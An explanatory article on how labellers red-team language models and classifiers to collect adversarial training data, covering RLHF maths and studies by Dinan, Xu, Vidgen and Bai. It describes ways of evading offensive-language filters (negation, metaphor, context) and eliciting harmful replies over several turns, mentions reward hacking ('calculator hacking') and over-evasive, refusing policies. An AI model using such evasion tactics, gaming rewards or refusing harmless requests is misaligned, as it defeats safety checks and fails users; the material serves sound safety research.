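# Paying labellers to find, choose or write a language model's worst outputs: how the data is collected and used, and what it costs

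## What labellers do in preference training, and why some are told to look for bad outputs

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Training on a very large body of text makes it fluent but does not show which of its possible replies a person would want. Developers add this information afterwards, and much of it has come from labellers, people paid to write, compare or grade text. Usually a labeller reads two or more replies to the same request and records which is better. In an adversarial set-up, the labeller instead tries to make the model fail, picks the worse reply, or writes a flawed one on purpose. The developer then uses the results to train or test the systems that are supposed to recognise failures.

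Labellers still do both kinds of work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing" as the jobs of the workers the company engages through outside platforms. Lambert (2025) writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it is unknown how much of the preference data behind the newest models comes from people and how much comes from other models.

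### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the established way of using such judgements to change a model. The recipe that Lambert treats as canonical comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. In the first step, they wrote good answers to prompts (the text that a user sends to the model), and OpenAI trained its general model, GPT-3, to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts.

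In the second step, labellers ranked between four and nine replies to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking four replies gives six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36. For each comparison, usually only one labeller judged the replies. When more than one did, they agreed about 73% of the time.

OpenAI then fitted a reward model to these comparisons. A reward model reads a prompt and a reply and puts out a single number, the score. Write r(A) for the score of reply A. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of contests between pairs, turns two scores into a probability:

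P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

The formula comes from giving each reply a positive strength, exp(r), and setting the probability that A wins to A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 2 and 0 give A a probability of about 0.88, as do scores of 102 and 100.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the choices that labellers actually made come out as probable as possible. For a single comparison the quantity to minimise, the loss, is

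loss = −log P(the reply the labeller preferred beats the other)

If the reward model again scores A at 2 and B at 0, the loss is 0.13 when the labeller preferred A and 2.13 when the labeller preferred B. The correction is also larger in the second case, because the slope of the loss equals the probability the model gave to the labeller preferring the other response, which is 0.12 in the first case and 0.88 in the second. A comparison that the reward model already predicts well therefore changes the model little, so a developer with a fixed budget has some reason to pay for comparisons that the model gets wrong.

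The third step needs no labels. The policy, which is the language model in training, writes replies to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting from the first step's model, to avoid over-optimizing for the score. Developers can repeat the second and third steps, collecting new comparisons on the improved policy. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert lists it alongside imitation of good answers and a newer kind of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

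### What ordinary collection misses

In ordinary preference data collection, labellers judge whatever replies the model gives and aren't asked to make it fail, so they can miss rare failures. Suppose a model fails badly in one reply out of 10,000. A random sample of 10,000 replies has about a 37% chance of containing no such failure ((1 − 1/10,000)^10,000). The developer would need to sample about 30,000 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

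After release the same model meets far more queries than that. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and deployed traffic at billions a day. Per billion queries, a one-in-10,000 failure occurs 100,000 times. Queries are not equally risky, of course, so Jones and colleagues write the risk in a more general form. If query i has probability p_i of producing the bad output, the chance of at least one bad output in n queries is

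1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

Often a few queries with unusually high p_i account for most of this risk, and a small random sample is likely to miss them.

Measured rates show that the example is realistic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) graded samples of real ChatGPT traffic for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. One was a way of gaming the training reward that they call calculator hacking. It occurred in GPT-5.4 at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000, or about one in 2,800, so 10,000 random conversations would contain three or four cases on average. The whole study covered about 1.3 million conversations, but even a sample of that size would have an 88% chance of containing no case of a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues therefore still consider deliberate stress-testing crucial for rare risks.

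Deliberately searching for failures can show that they exist, but random sampling is better for measuring how common they are. When the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of 1.5 or more from one model to the next, replaying ordinary traffic through the new model correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time. A test built from prompts that had caused trouble before was right 54% of the time, which is close to chance.

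When a failure is rare, the reward model sees almost no examples of it during training. InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts, with four to nine replies each, give between 130,000 and 300,000 replies in total. A one-in-10,000 failure would appear in 13 to 30 of them. When Ouyang and colleagues evaluated their models, they had labellers flag violent content, harmful advice, denigration of protected groups and similar problems, but these flags were too rare on customers' prompts to show statistically significant differences between models.

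A reward model can also be confidently wrong about kinds of text it wasn't trained on. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) checked whether labellers chose the reply that Anthropic's reward models scored higher as often as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts from the score gap. They very nearly did on held-out comparisons similar to the training data. The researchers then tested two human-written replies to a request to explain US presidential elections. One admitted ignorance, and the other was fluent but contained subtle errors. The reward models strongly preferred the second, and Bai and colleagues suggest this was because they had been trained only on text from language models.

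Such mistakes matter more because the third step of RLHF changes what the policy writes. It raises the probability of replies that score well, including those that do so by mistake. The paper *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) points out that the policy may come to favour outputs that were rare or absent in the preference data, and good accuracy on that data does not guarantee accuracy on these outputs.

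*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of how RLHF can make a rare bad reply common. A model has three possible replies to a prompt, with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and true quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model ranks the two common replies correctly, so it looks accurate on an ordinary sample, but it gives the rare third reply the highest score. RLHF multiplies each probability by exp(r/λ) and rescales, where r is the reward model's score and λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. The third reply starts out 24.5 times less likely than the best one and becomes equally likely when its score is higher by 3.2 times λ. With a larger gap in score or a weaker penalty, the worst reply becomes the most likely.

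Bai and colleagues saw the same kind of divergence in real training. They split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, then trained a policy against one reward model and scored its replies with both. The two sets of scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training scored the policy higher than the independent one did.

More ordinary data may not fix this. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that standard RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited data, because the reward model learned from an earlier model's text. It proposes reweighting the existing comparisons to match what the policy writes now. Another remedy is to collect new comparisons on the current model, which Lambert says are usually assumed to be the best data. Both remedies help with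 text that the policy has begun to write often, but they don't give labellers a reason to look for a failure that it produces once in 10,000 replies.

### Eliciting, selecting and writing

Developers instruct adversarial labellers to find such failures or deliberately create them. The simplest version of the job is eliciting, which means provoking a bad output. For example, a labeller who suspects that a travel assistant goes along with whatever customers assume might ask it which bridge in Madrid has the best view over the Danube, and keep rephrasing the question until it recommends one. This gives the developer a prompt and a bad output, which someone still has to label as bad. Eliciting is the core of red-teaming, the deliberate probing of a model for harmful or faulty behaviour.

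In selecting, the labeller picks the worst of several outputs. Suppose a model writes two versions of a soup recipe scaled from four people to six. Both increase the other ingredients by half, but one triples the salt, so the labeller marks that one as worse. This produces a normal preference comparison, because the loss depends only on which reply won and which lost, not on which one the labeller was asked to name. The developer does have to keep track of whether labellers were asked for the better or the worse reply, since recording the chosen reply as the preferred one would train the reward model to score worse replies higher. Selecting is easy to combine with eliciting, as the crowdworkers who produced Bai and colleagues' harmlessness data did.

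Labellers can also write bad outputs themselves, without using a model. For example, a labeller might take a correct summary of a train timetable, change one departure time, keep the confident tone and note where the error is. The developer can then test whether a grader (a person, reward model or other model that judges quality) finds the error. Because the labeller planted it, the developer already knows it is there. However, the mistakes people think of may not resemble the ones models make.

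An adversarial labeller seeks out bad outputs but labels them truthfully, whereas a malicious labeller corrupts the data against the developer's wishes, for instance by recording the salty soup as the better reply. The text in their two records can be identical, but the labels have opposite effects on the reward model. A single false label is hard to tell from an honest difference of opinion, because honest labellers may disagree about a quarter of the time, as InstructGPT's did, and most comparisons have only one labeller.

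### The proposal in the InstructGPT paper

Ouyang and colleagues collected their data in the ordinary way throughout. Their prompts came from OpenAI's customers and from labellers asked to make up varied tasks. When labelling training data, the labellers put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. They preferred the replies of the resulting InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

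The largest InstructGPT model still made simple mistakes. It accepted false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, including that a sock might help the brain out of its altered state. It also hedged. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball into a pumpkin at high speed, which according to the paper would probably make the pumpkin explode, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and went through the factors involved.

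Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the model accepted false premises because few training prompts contained them, which gave it little to generalise from. They thought the hedging came partly from instructions telling labellers to reward epistemic humility. Labellers therefore probably tended to reward hedged replies, and the reward model learned to do the same. Ouyang and colleagues believed that adversarial data collection could "dramatically" reduce both faults. In their list of open questions, they also suggested using it to reduce toxic, biased and otherwise harmful outputs: labellers would find the model's worst behaviour, and the developer would label it and add it to the dataset. In both places they cited 2019 work by Dinan and colleagues, who had people attack a classifier of offensive language.

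The argument for telling labellers to look for bad outputs is stronger for false premises than for hedging. If models accept false premises because they have seen too few examples, labellers who set out to write trick questions will supply more. But if the paper's diagnosis is right, the hedging came from what labellers rewarded, and more examples will not fix that by themselves. Labellers can provoke many evasive answers, but if their instructions still favour humility, they may choose the evasive answer again. The developer would also have to change the instructions for judging, and it would then be hard to tell whether the new examples or the new instructions had reduced the hedging.

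Ouyang and colleagues did not test either idea. The paper contains no adversarially collected training set and no model trained on one to compare with InstructGPT, so the dramatic reduction was a conjecture.

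## Breaking a classifier, retraining it and repeating

*Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019), which the InstructGPT paper cited, made the comparison missing from that paper. The researchers wanted a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to recognise offensive chat messages even when the sender was trying to get past it. They trained one classifier on messages that labellers had written to fool it, and another on messages that labellers had written without a classifier to fool. The name comes from secure programming, where people look for security flaws in software so that its builders can fix them.

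### How the loop runs

Dinan and colleagues built their baseline detector from BERT, a language model that can be adapted to classify text. They trained it on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, roughly a tenth of which were offensive.

Labellers then tried to break the detector by writing messages that they found offensive but hoped it would classify as safe. A message counted as offensive if it was not "ok to send in a friendly conversation with someone you just met online". Labellers could win up to five points a round, with two tries at each point, and saw the detector's classification after every try. The points did not affect their pay. Half the time, the interface gave them a topic, such as bowling or Gouda cheese, to keep the messages varied.

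Each of the three rounds produced 1,000 offensive messages. After each round, the researchers trained a new detector on the Wikipedia comments and the messages from all the rounds so far. From the second round on, labellers had to get each message past both the baseline and the newest detector. The researchers then added nine safe messages for every offensive one, the same proportion as in the Wikipedia data. The safe messages came from an existing collection of small talk between crowdworkers, and two labellers checked each one.

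A parallel group got the same instructions but had no detector to beat. They also wrote 3,000 offensive messages, which the researchers mixed with safe ones in the same way.

The detector became harder to fool each round. Labellers' average score out of 5 fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third, and the share of messages that got through fell from 74% to 31% to 18%. The two sets of figures agree. If a message gets through with probability p, a labeller with two tries wins the point with probability 1 − (1 − p)², so a p of 0.18 gives about 1.6 points out of 5.

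The score of 1.6 is for the detector trained on the first two rounds, which labellers attacked in the third. They attacked the final detector only in a fourth round with different rules, where they saw part of a conversation and wrote the next reply. The average score rose to 2.89. Context lets people be rude in words that are harmless by themselves. In one example, a person mentions working at a gas station, and the other tells them they need to follow their dream of not working in one. It is unclear how much easier this round was, because according to the paper's appendix 77% of messages got past both detectors, which would imply a score of about 4.7.

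The detector did better when it was given the conversation as well as the message. On these replies, the best version's F1 score (explained below) was 66.4 with the conversation and 59.0 without it.

### What the retrained detector gained and lost

Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are offensive, and recall is the share of offensive messages that the detector flags. F1 combines them:

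F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It is high only when both are high. Dinan and colleagues report it as a percentage. The figures here are for the baseline and the two detectors trained on all three rounds of extra data.

| Test messages | Baseline (Wikipedia only) | Plus ordinary examples | Plus adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.4 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
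| Written with no detector to beat | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Written to fool a detector, all rounds | 0 | 41.8 | 67.6 |

The last two tests each contain 300 offensive messages and 2,700 safe ones, so the precision and recall figures can be converted to counts. Of the 300 messages written to fool a detector, the adversarially trained detector caught 195 and the ordinary one caught 86. Of the 300 offensive messages written without that aim, the adversarially trained detector caught 275 and the ordinary one caught 256. The adversarially trained detector had a lower F1 score on this second test because it also flagged 82 safe messages, while the ordinary one flagged 26.

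The same thing happened on Wikipedia comments. Recall rose from 81.5% for the baseline to 86.1% after three adversarial rounds, while precision fell from 85.3% to 71.4%, which means false alarms rose from about 15 to about 29 in every 100 flagged comments. The researchers set each detector's cut-off for calling a message offensive to suit its own kind of data, so a stricter cut-off might have restored some precision without new data, but with some loss of recall.

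A message entered the adversarial data only if the baseline had passed it as safe, so the baseline scores zero in the table however good it is. For the same reason, the detector trained on round one scores zero on round two, and the detector trained on rounds one and two scores zero on round three. The rise from 0 to 67.6 is therefore weak evidence of improvement. The comparison with the ordinary detector is more informative because nobody picked messages for fooling that detector, although the adversarial detector had the advantage of training on messages from the same game.

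Test sets made from one system's failures generally have this problem. In *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman calls adversarial collection promising for training data but "unfixably broken" as a way to create benchmark test sets.

The messages also changed. Words from a list of common obscenities appeared in 18.2% of the ordinary group's messages, but in only 2.6% of the adversarial messages in round one and 1.2% in round three. The word "not" became more common, appearing in 2.8% of the ordinary group's messages and 9.8% of those from the third adversarial round. The researchers also had people annotate 100 messages from each group without knowing which group they came from. Negation appeared in 23% of the adversarial sample and 12% of the ordinary one, figurative language appeared in 19% and 11%, and messages that required knowledge of the world to understand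 made up 14% and 8%. One labeller got past the detector with the phrase "snakes hiding in the grass", in which no single word is offensive.

The paper does not discuss a possible confound. Labellers playing a game wrote the offensive messages, while the safe ones came from strangers making small talk, so a detector could do well on the test partly by learning to tell the two settings apart. If clever insults contain many negations and metaphors and the small talk contains few, the detector could learn to treat a negation as evidence of offence. The ordinary group's data has the same flaw, but a detector trained on it can also use swearing, a real sign of offence that the adversarial messages hardly contain. Such shortcuts would explain the loss of precision on Wikipedia, but so would a detector that had simply become more likely to label any message offensive. A better design would have had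 labellers write tricky safe messages too.

### Attacking the chatbot instead of the detector

In this loop, Dinan and colleagues' labellers wrote the offensive text themselves, so the detector learns what hostile users write and not what a chatbot might answer. Xu, Ju and colleagues instead had labellers try to elicit unsafe replies from a chatbot, in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020) and *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (2021). Labellers held a 14-turn conversation with the chatbot and marked each of its replies as safe or unsafe. Three other people then checked the labels.

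The researchers collected 5,784 conversations with ten chatbots, almost 79,000 messages in all. About 40% of the messages were offensive, and a third of those came from the chatbots.

Many labellers began by swearing at the chatbot, which existing classifiers catch easily. Xu and colleagues then rewrote the instructions to suggest open questions about sensitive topics. The labellers' messages became less offensive and the chatbots' replies became more so. The labellers holding the conversations judged that the odds of an unsafe reply had doubled, but the people who checked afterwards judged that they had risen by only about a fifth. Labellers also improved with practice, both during a conversation and from one conversation to the next.

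A classifier trained on earlier data, including Dinan and colleagues' adversarial messages, had an F1 of about 61 on held-out conversations of this kind. Adding the new conversations to its training data raised the F1 to 80.8. A version given each message without its context still reached 78.3, so most of the gain came from the adversarial examples rather than the context.

Xu and colleagues then used the classifier as a filter. When it flagged the user's message or the chatbot's planned reply, the system instead proposed a random new topic, such as Cheetos or the singer Gary Numan. On 180 held-out adversarial conversations, the unfiltered chatbot gave a safe reply in 55.0% of cases. A filter trained without the new conversations raised this to 87.2%, and one trained with them raised it to 94.4%. Only the improvement from the first filter to the second, which cut unsafe replies from 23 to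 10, should be attributed to the new data.

The better filter interrupted friendly conversations less often, changing the subject in 0.3% of replies, against 2.6% for the filter without the new data. This contrasts with the false alarms in Dinan and colleagues' experiment, and the labelling may partly explain the difference. Because labellers marked whole conversations, the training set held about 42,000 safe messages from the same people and chatbots as its 27,000 offensive ones, so a message's source no longer revealed whether it was offensive. But a filter trained on automatically labelled Reddit posts and chat instead of the new conversations also interrupted in only 0.3% of replies, so the new data may not explain the low rate.

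The 94.4% also doesn't measure how well the system stands up to attack. The 180 conversations came from attacks on six other chatbots, and Xu and colleagues graded only the last reply in each. Labellers never searched the finished system for weak points. Some old attacks still worked on it. For example, when asked whether it had a least favourite country, the chatbot answered that it lived in the US and hated it there.

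Other papers adopted both the test and the task. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021) used the same 180 conversations to test other chatbots. *LaMDA* (2022), which describes a family of Google dialogue models, told labellers to try to provoke an unsafe reply at every turn, over five to ten exchanges.

### Hate speech, with mistakes in both directions

In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) fixed the imbalance in the original loop. Their 20 trained labellers wrote both hateful text that a classifier would pass and harmless text that it would flag. Over four rounds they produced 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful.

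From the second round on, half the entries were edits of existing ones. A labeller changed as little as possible while reversing the correct label, for example by redirecting an insult from an ethnic group to the local council. The original and its edit share most of their words, so the classifier can't separate them by topic or style. Labellers made these edits without seeing the classifier's predictions. Other labellers checked the entries, and experts settled disputed cases.

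The researchers kept adjusting the task. In the second round they gave labellers a list of the classifier's known weaknesses, such as misspellings and rhetorical questions. When labellers started reusing one sentence with different groups inserted, which the classifier soon learned to recognise, the researchers banned such templates. The classifier also did much worse on text from labellers whose work it hadn't been trained on, so the researchers took about half of each test set from such labellers. In the last two rounds labellers based their entries on real hate sites.

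The first classifier, trained on about 469,000 entries from public datasets, got 54.7% of the labellers' entries wrong. The rate fell to 34.3% in the second round and 27.8% in the third, then stayed almost flat at 27.7% in the fourth. Vidgen and colleagues point out that the labellers were also improving, so a classifier can get better even when its error rate stays flat. Fixed tests avoid this problem, but they also show little gain at the end. On the round-four test set, the classifier used in round three had an F1 (averaged over hateful and harmless text) of 74.8, and its successor scored 76.0. A classifier trained on the round-two entries alone reached 74.9. The second round, which introduced both the edits and the list of weaknesses, therefore provided most of the training benefit for the later, harder entries.

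The improvement was larger on HateCheck, an outside set of 3,728 short cases that test for specific weaknesses in hate-speech classifiers. Accuracy rose from 60% for the first classifier to 95% for the last, with similar results on hateful and harmless cases. The second classifier, trained before the edits existed, scored 91% on hateful cases but 67% on harmless ones, which was below the first classifier's score on harmless cases. Its new training data was 65% hateful. As in Dinan and colleagues' experiment, early adversarial training made the classifier too likely to flag harmless text, and here later rounds with more balanced data corrected the problem.

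The list of weaknesses given to labellers includes many of the same weaknesses that HateCheck tests, so HateCheck is not fully independent evidence. The study also had no comparison group of labellers who wrote entries without trying to fool a classifier. Careful work by trained labellers might therefore explain part of the gain. The quantity of data probably doesn't explain it, because the first classifier did so badly after training on 469,000 entries.

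### When more rounds stop helping

These experiments ran for three or four rounds. Redwood Research later used a similar loop on a classifier of injuries in fiction, and Wallace and colleagues ran one for 20 rounds. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, asked what such a loop can guarantee mathematically. Their basic model makes five assumptions:

- There is a fixed population of cases, and some classifier of the kind being trained gets all of them right.
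- Each round's classifier is wrong on at most a share ε of its training data.
- Labellers return a perfectly representative sample of everything the current classifier gets wrong.
- Each round's training data mixes the original data and every earlier batch of errors in equal parts.
- The final answer is a majority vote among the classifiers from all rounds.

Real labellers find only some of the errors, usually the ones that are easy to think of. The assumptions therefore favour the loop, which makes the negative results stronger.

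If training were perfect (ε = 0), no classifier would repeat an earlier one's mistake. Each case would then fool at most one classifier, so a majority vote among three would always be right.

With imperfect training, suppose for simplicity that the original data matches the population. The first classifier is wrong on at most ε of the population. The second trains on data that is half original cases and half the first classifier's errors. All its mistakes could fall in one half, so its error rate on either half can be as high as 2ε. The first two classifiers are therefore both wrong on at most 2ε × ε = 2ε² of the population. The third trains on three equal parts and can be wrong on up to 3ε of any of them, so it shares at most 3ε × ε = 3ε² with the first and 3ε × 2ε = 6ε² with the second. The vote fails only where at least two classifiers are wrong:

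error of the vote ≤ 2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε²

If ε is 1%, three rounds bring the guaranteed error down to 0.11%. If ε is above about 9%, the bound is higher than ε, so it does not guarantee any improvement. When the original data differs from the population, the bound grows by 8εd, where d measures the difference.

Further rounds cannot improve this guarantee beyond the order of ε². Shirali and colleagues prove that for any number of rounds, and any way of weighting the data or the votes, there is a population and a sequence of classifiers that follows the rules but whose vote is wrong on at least ε²/8 of cases. In their construction, every classifier gets the same small core of cases wrong, plus a larger set that changes each time. The core is such a small part of each batch of errors that a classifier can keep getting it wrong without exceeding the allowed error rate of ε.

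A fourth round could still help, because with ε at 1% the lower limit is 0.00125%, far below the 0.11% that three rounds guarantee. The theorem also describes only the worst case. To see whether bad sequences turn up in practice, the researchers simulated the loop on a set of images and a set of sentence pairs, giving more weight to whatever each new classifier got wrong. They kept only cases that an earlier classifier of the same type had got right, so zero error was possible. The vote never reached zero error over 20 or more rounds, but the classifiers were very small and no people were involved.

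A more elaborate loop lowers the error further in theory, to the order of ε³. It runs three rounds, treats the vote among the resulting classifiers as a single classifier, collects the errors of that vote, and repeats the whole procedure twice more. Labellers therefore have to work through nine rounds in sequence.

The experiments above all used the newest classifier instead of a vote, and for that classifier the guarantee weakens with each round. The argument that gave 2ε and 3ε gives an error of up to tε on the original data for the classifier from round t, because that data makes up a shrinking part of the mix. The performance of Dinan and colleagues' detectors on Wikipedia comments also fell, from an F1 of 83.4 for the baseline to 81.3, 78.9 and 78.0 after one, two and three adversarial rounds. Their data mix was different, so the theorem doesn't apply directly, but it still suggests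 that a developer should keep testing on ordinary data and be ready to give it more weight.

Disagreement between labellers makes things worse. Suppose people disagree so much about 10% of cases that the labels for them are effectively random. Any classifier will get about half of these wrong, which is 5% of all cases. If it is wrong on at most another 1% elsewhere, then at least five out of six errors that labellers find are cases with no settled answer. Shirali and colleagues prove that when the share of random labels is larger than ε, such cases come to make up a substantial part of the training data over a number of rounds that grows with the ratio between the two.

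People disagree about what is offensive. Agreement among Vidgen and colleagues' labellers fell from 0.82 in the second round to 0.55 in the third and 0.52 in the fourth, as the entries shifted towards subtler forms of hate. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Experts reviewed the disputed entries and gave each a single label, but a classifier trained on those labels learns the experts' view of cases that other careful readers would decide differently.

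## Choosing the more harmful of two replies to train a reward model

Dinan, Xu, Vidgen and their colleagues trained detectors to classify messages as acceptable or unacceptable. A reward model has to rank replies to the same prompt, so it is trained on comparisons. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected these by asking each worker both to provoke a harmful reply and to pick the more harmful of two replies.

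### From an attack to a training comparison

The worker opens with a message meant to draw out a harmful reply, such as a request for help planning a bank robbery. The interface shows two replies. The worker picks the more harmful one, which becomes part of the conversation, and then writes the next message. A typical conversation produces about four comparisons, each made up of the conversation so far and the two replies to it.

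Workers also indicated how strong their preference was. Bai and colleagues threw out comparisons at the weakest setting and gave all the others equal weight. If an attack fails and the two replies are equally harmless, the worker should choose the weakest setting, so the turn adds nothing to the dataset.

Because the worker picks the worse reply, the label must be inverted. If the worker picks A as more harmful, B is recorded as the preferred reply, and the loss is −log P(B preferred to A). Anthropic's notes on the public version of the dataset say that each line holds a pair of texts, one "chosen" and one "rejected". In the harmlessness part, "chosen" therefore marks the reply that the worker did not pick. Getting the sign wrong can ruin a model. Bai and colleagues recall that other researchers accidentally flipped it while training GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on human preferences. The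 model still wrote natural language, but it had learned to be as negative as possible.

For a second dataset, workers used nearly the same interface to ask for help with ordinary tasks, and picked the more helpful reply. The two datasets came from three kinds of model:

| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
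| Starting model with rejection sampling | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models trained with RLHF, updated roughly weekly | 22,000 | 0 |

The starting model had 52 billion parameters. Anthropic had trained it to behave as if every conversation began with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers. In rejection sampling, this model writes several replies (usually 16), an earlier reward model scores them, and the worker sees only the highest-scoring one.

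Rejection sampling makes a red-teamer's job much harder. If the reward model always ranked harmless replies above harmful ones, a harmful reply would reach the worker only when all 16 replies were harmful. If each reply independently had a 20% chance of being harmful, the probability of that would be 0.2^16, or less than one in 100 billion. So in practice, nearly every harmful reply that reaches the worker does so because the reward model scored it too highly.

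Dinan and colleagues had labellers attack each new detector in turn to collect the mistakes that remained after training. Such mistakes make up a small part of the data here. About 95% of the harmlessness comparisons come from the starting model, and none come from a model that had already been through RLHF, so the reward model learned mostly from the starting model's misbehaviour.

### What picking the worse reply changes

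Picking the worse of two replies is as informative as picking the better one, but with more than two replies, picking the worst and picking the best give different information. Suppose a labeller would rank four replies A, B, C, D from best to worst. Picking the worst shows only that A, B and C each beat D, while picking the best shows only that A beats B, C and D. Either choice gives three pairwise comparisons, against six for a full ranking.

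Picking the worst of four replies gives three comparisons, as does picking the best. Which three are more useful depends on how common harmful replies are. If exactly one of the four is harmful, picking the worst gives three comparisons between a harmless reply and a harmful one. Picking the best gives only one, because the other two compare harmless replies with each other. If three of the four are harmful, picking the best gives three such comparisons and picking the worst gives one. When each reply has a 20% chance of being harmful, picking the worst gives 1.56 harmless-against-harmful comparisons on average, and picking the best gives 0.79. As harmful replies become rarer, the ratio approaches three to one.

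Worst-of-four data doesn't show which of the acceptable replies is best, but RLHF pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highest. A reward model trained only on such choices could be good at recognising bad replies but have little basis for ranking the rest.

Bai and colleagues showed two replies, so the selection itself cost them no information. What it did change was the history of the conversation, because the picked reply stayed in it. Take the 20% figure again. The worse of two replies is harmful unless both are harmless, so its probability of being harmful is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The better one is harmful only if both are, which has a probability of 0.2² = 0.04. After three turns, the probability that the history contains at least one harmful reply is

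- 1 − (1 − 0.36)³ ≈ 0.74 if the worse reply is always kept
- 1 − (1 − 0.04)³ ≈ 0.12 if the better reply is always kept

The real difference is probably larger, because language models tend to continue a conversation in the same manner, so one harmful reply makes another more likely.

So by the fourth turn, workers are mostly comparing replies from an assistant that has already misbehaved. They rarely see one that has behaved well for three turns and is still under pressure, which is the situation a successfully trained assistant would face. Bai and colleagues came to see this as a flaw. They wanted the model to act as a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the person out of it, but their data contained few examples of such replies after the first turn. They partly blamed this for the evasiveness of their early policies, and recommended that others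 have workers choose the reply that moves the conversation in a better direction.

The researchers let workers keep the worse reply so that the workers could fully exploit the model's weaknesses. In early versions of the experiment, workers had to provoke harmful behaviour and then pick the less harmful reply. Some found this confusing and made mistakes, and with only two replies to choose from, each mistake reversed the label.

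The two effects can be separated, however. An interface could ask for the more harmful reply, which suits a labeller who is trying to elicit harm, and then continue the conversation from the other reply or from one picked at random. The labels would be just as informative and the conversation histories would be less one-sided, but attacks that build up over several turns would succeed less often.

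### Why the reward model needs both datasets

Bai and colleagues trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the share of harmlessness data from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. A reward model trained on only one of the two datasets did much worse than chance on the other.

A reward model that had learned nothing relevant would be right about half the time, so one that scores well below half has learned a rule that gives the wrong answer on the other dataset. The rule probably depends on how full the answer is. The fuller answer is usually better when someone asks for a recipe, but more harmful when someone asks for help with a crime. A reward model trained only on recipes will score the fuller answer higher in both cases, and one trained only on attacks may score "I can't answer that" above a recipe.

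*Elephant in the Room* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2024) found a similar split when it tested publicly available reward models on a cleaned version of the dataset. One model, Beaver-7B, picked the right reply in 62% of the harmlessness comparisons but in only 25% of one set of helpfulness comparisons.

Reward models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons did well on both, and larger models were less sensitive to the proportions. Because there were fewer harmlessness comparisons, Bai and colleagues also tried multiplying the loss on them by a factor of up to ten. Average accuracy on the two test sets was higher with a factor of two or three than without one. Raising the factor from one to ten reduced helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% in the smallest reward model (13 million parameters), but by only 1.5% in the one with 52 billion.

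Bai and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained on the mixture may first identify the type of request and then apply the matching rule. Dinan and colleagues' detector could use the source of a message as a shortcut to predict whether it was offensive. Here the prompt can't reveal which reply won, because both replies in a pair answer the same prompt. But if a harmless question resembles an attack, the reward model may apply the wrong rule and score a refusal higher, and the policy may then learn to refuse such questions.

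There is some evidence that what the reward models learned carried over to conversations from different chatbots and labellers. Bai and colleagues ran their reward models on Xu and colleagues' adversarial conversations, and the chatbot replies that labellers had marked as harmful scored significantly lower than the others. This test used only the first chatbot reply in each conversation, so it did not cover attacks that build up over several turns.

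### What counted as harmful

Bai and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined and let workers rely on their own intuitions. They hoped that a large and varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller one with careful checks. They selected regular workers by reading samples of their conversations and judging how sophisticated and varied the writing was. They did not filter workers by how well their labels agreed with other people's.

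A later message to the regular workers suggested new ways of tricking the model and told them to treat factual errors, or at least confident ones, as harmful when the information was important. It also proposed nonsense questions, such as why it is important to include machine screws when cooking pasta. Ouyang and colleagues hoped adversarial labellers would supply false-premise questions of this kind. The public files contain only the paired texts, with no labels showing whether a comparison was decided by a false premise, an insult or a crime.

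When labellers have no definition of harm, it matters who they are. The workers outside the regular group mainly did red-teaming, and most of them came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Of the 115 who answered an anonymous survey, 94 were white.

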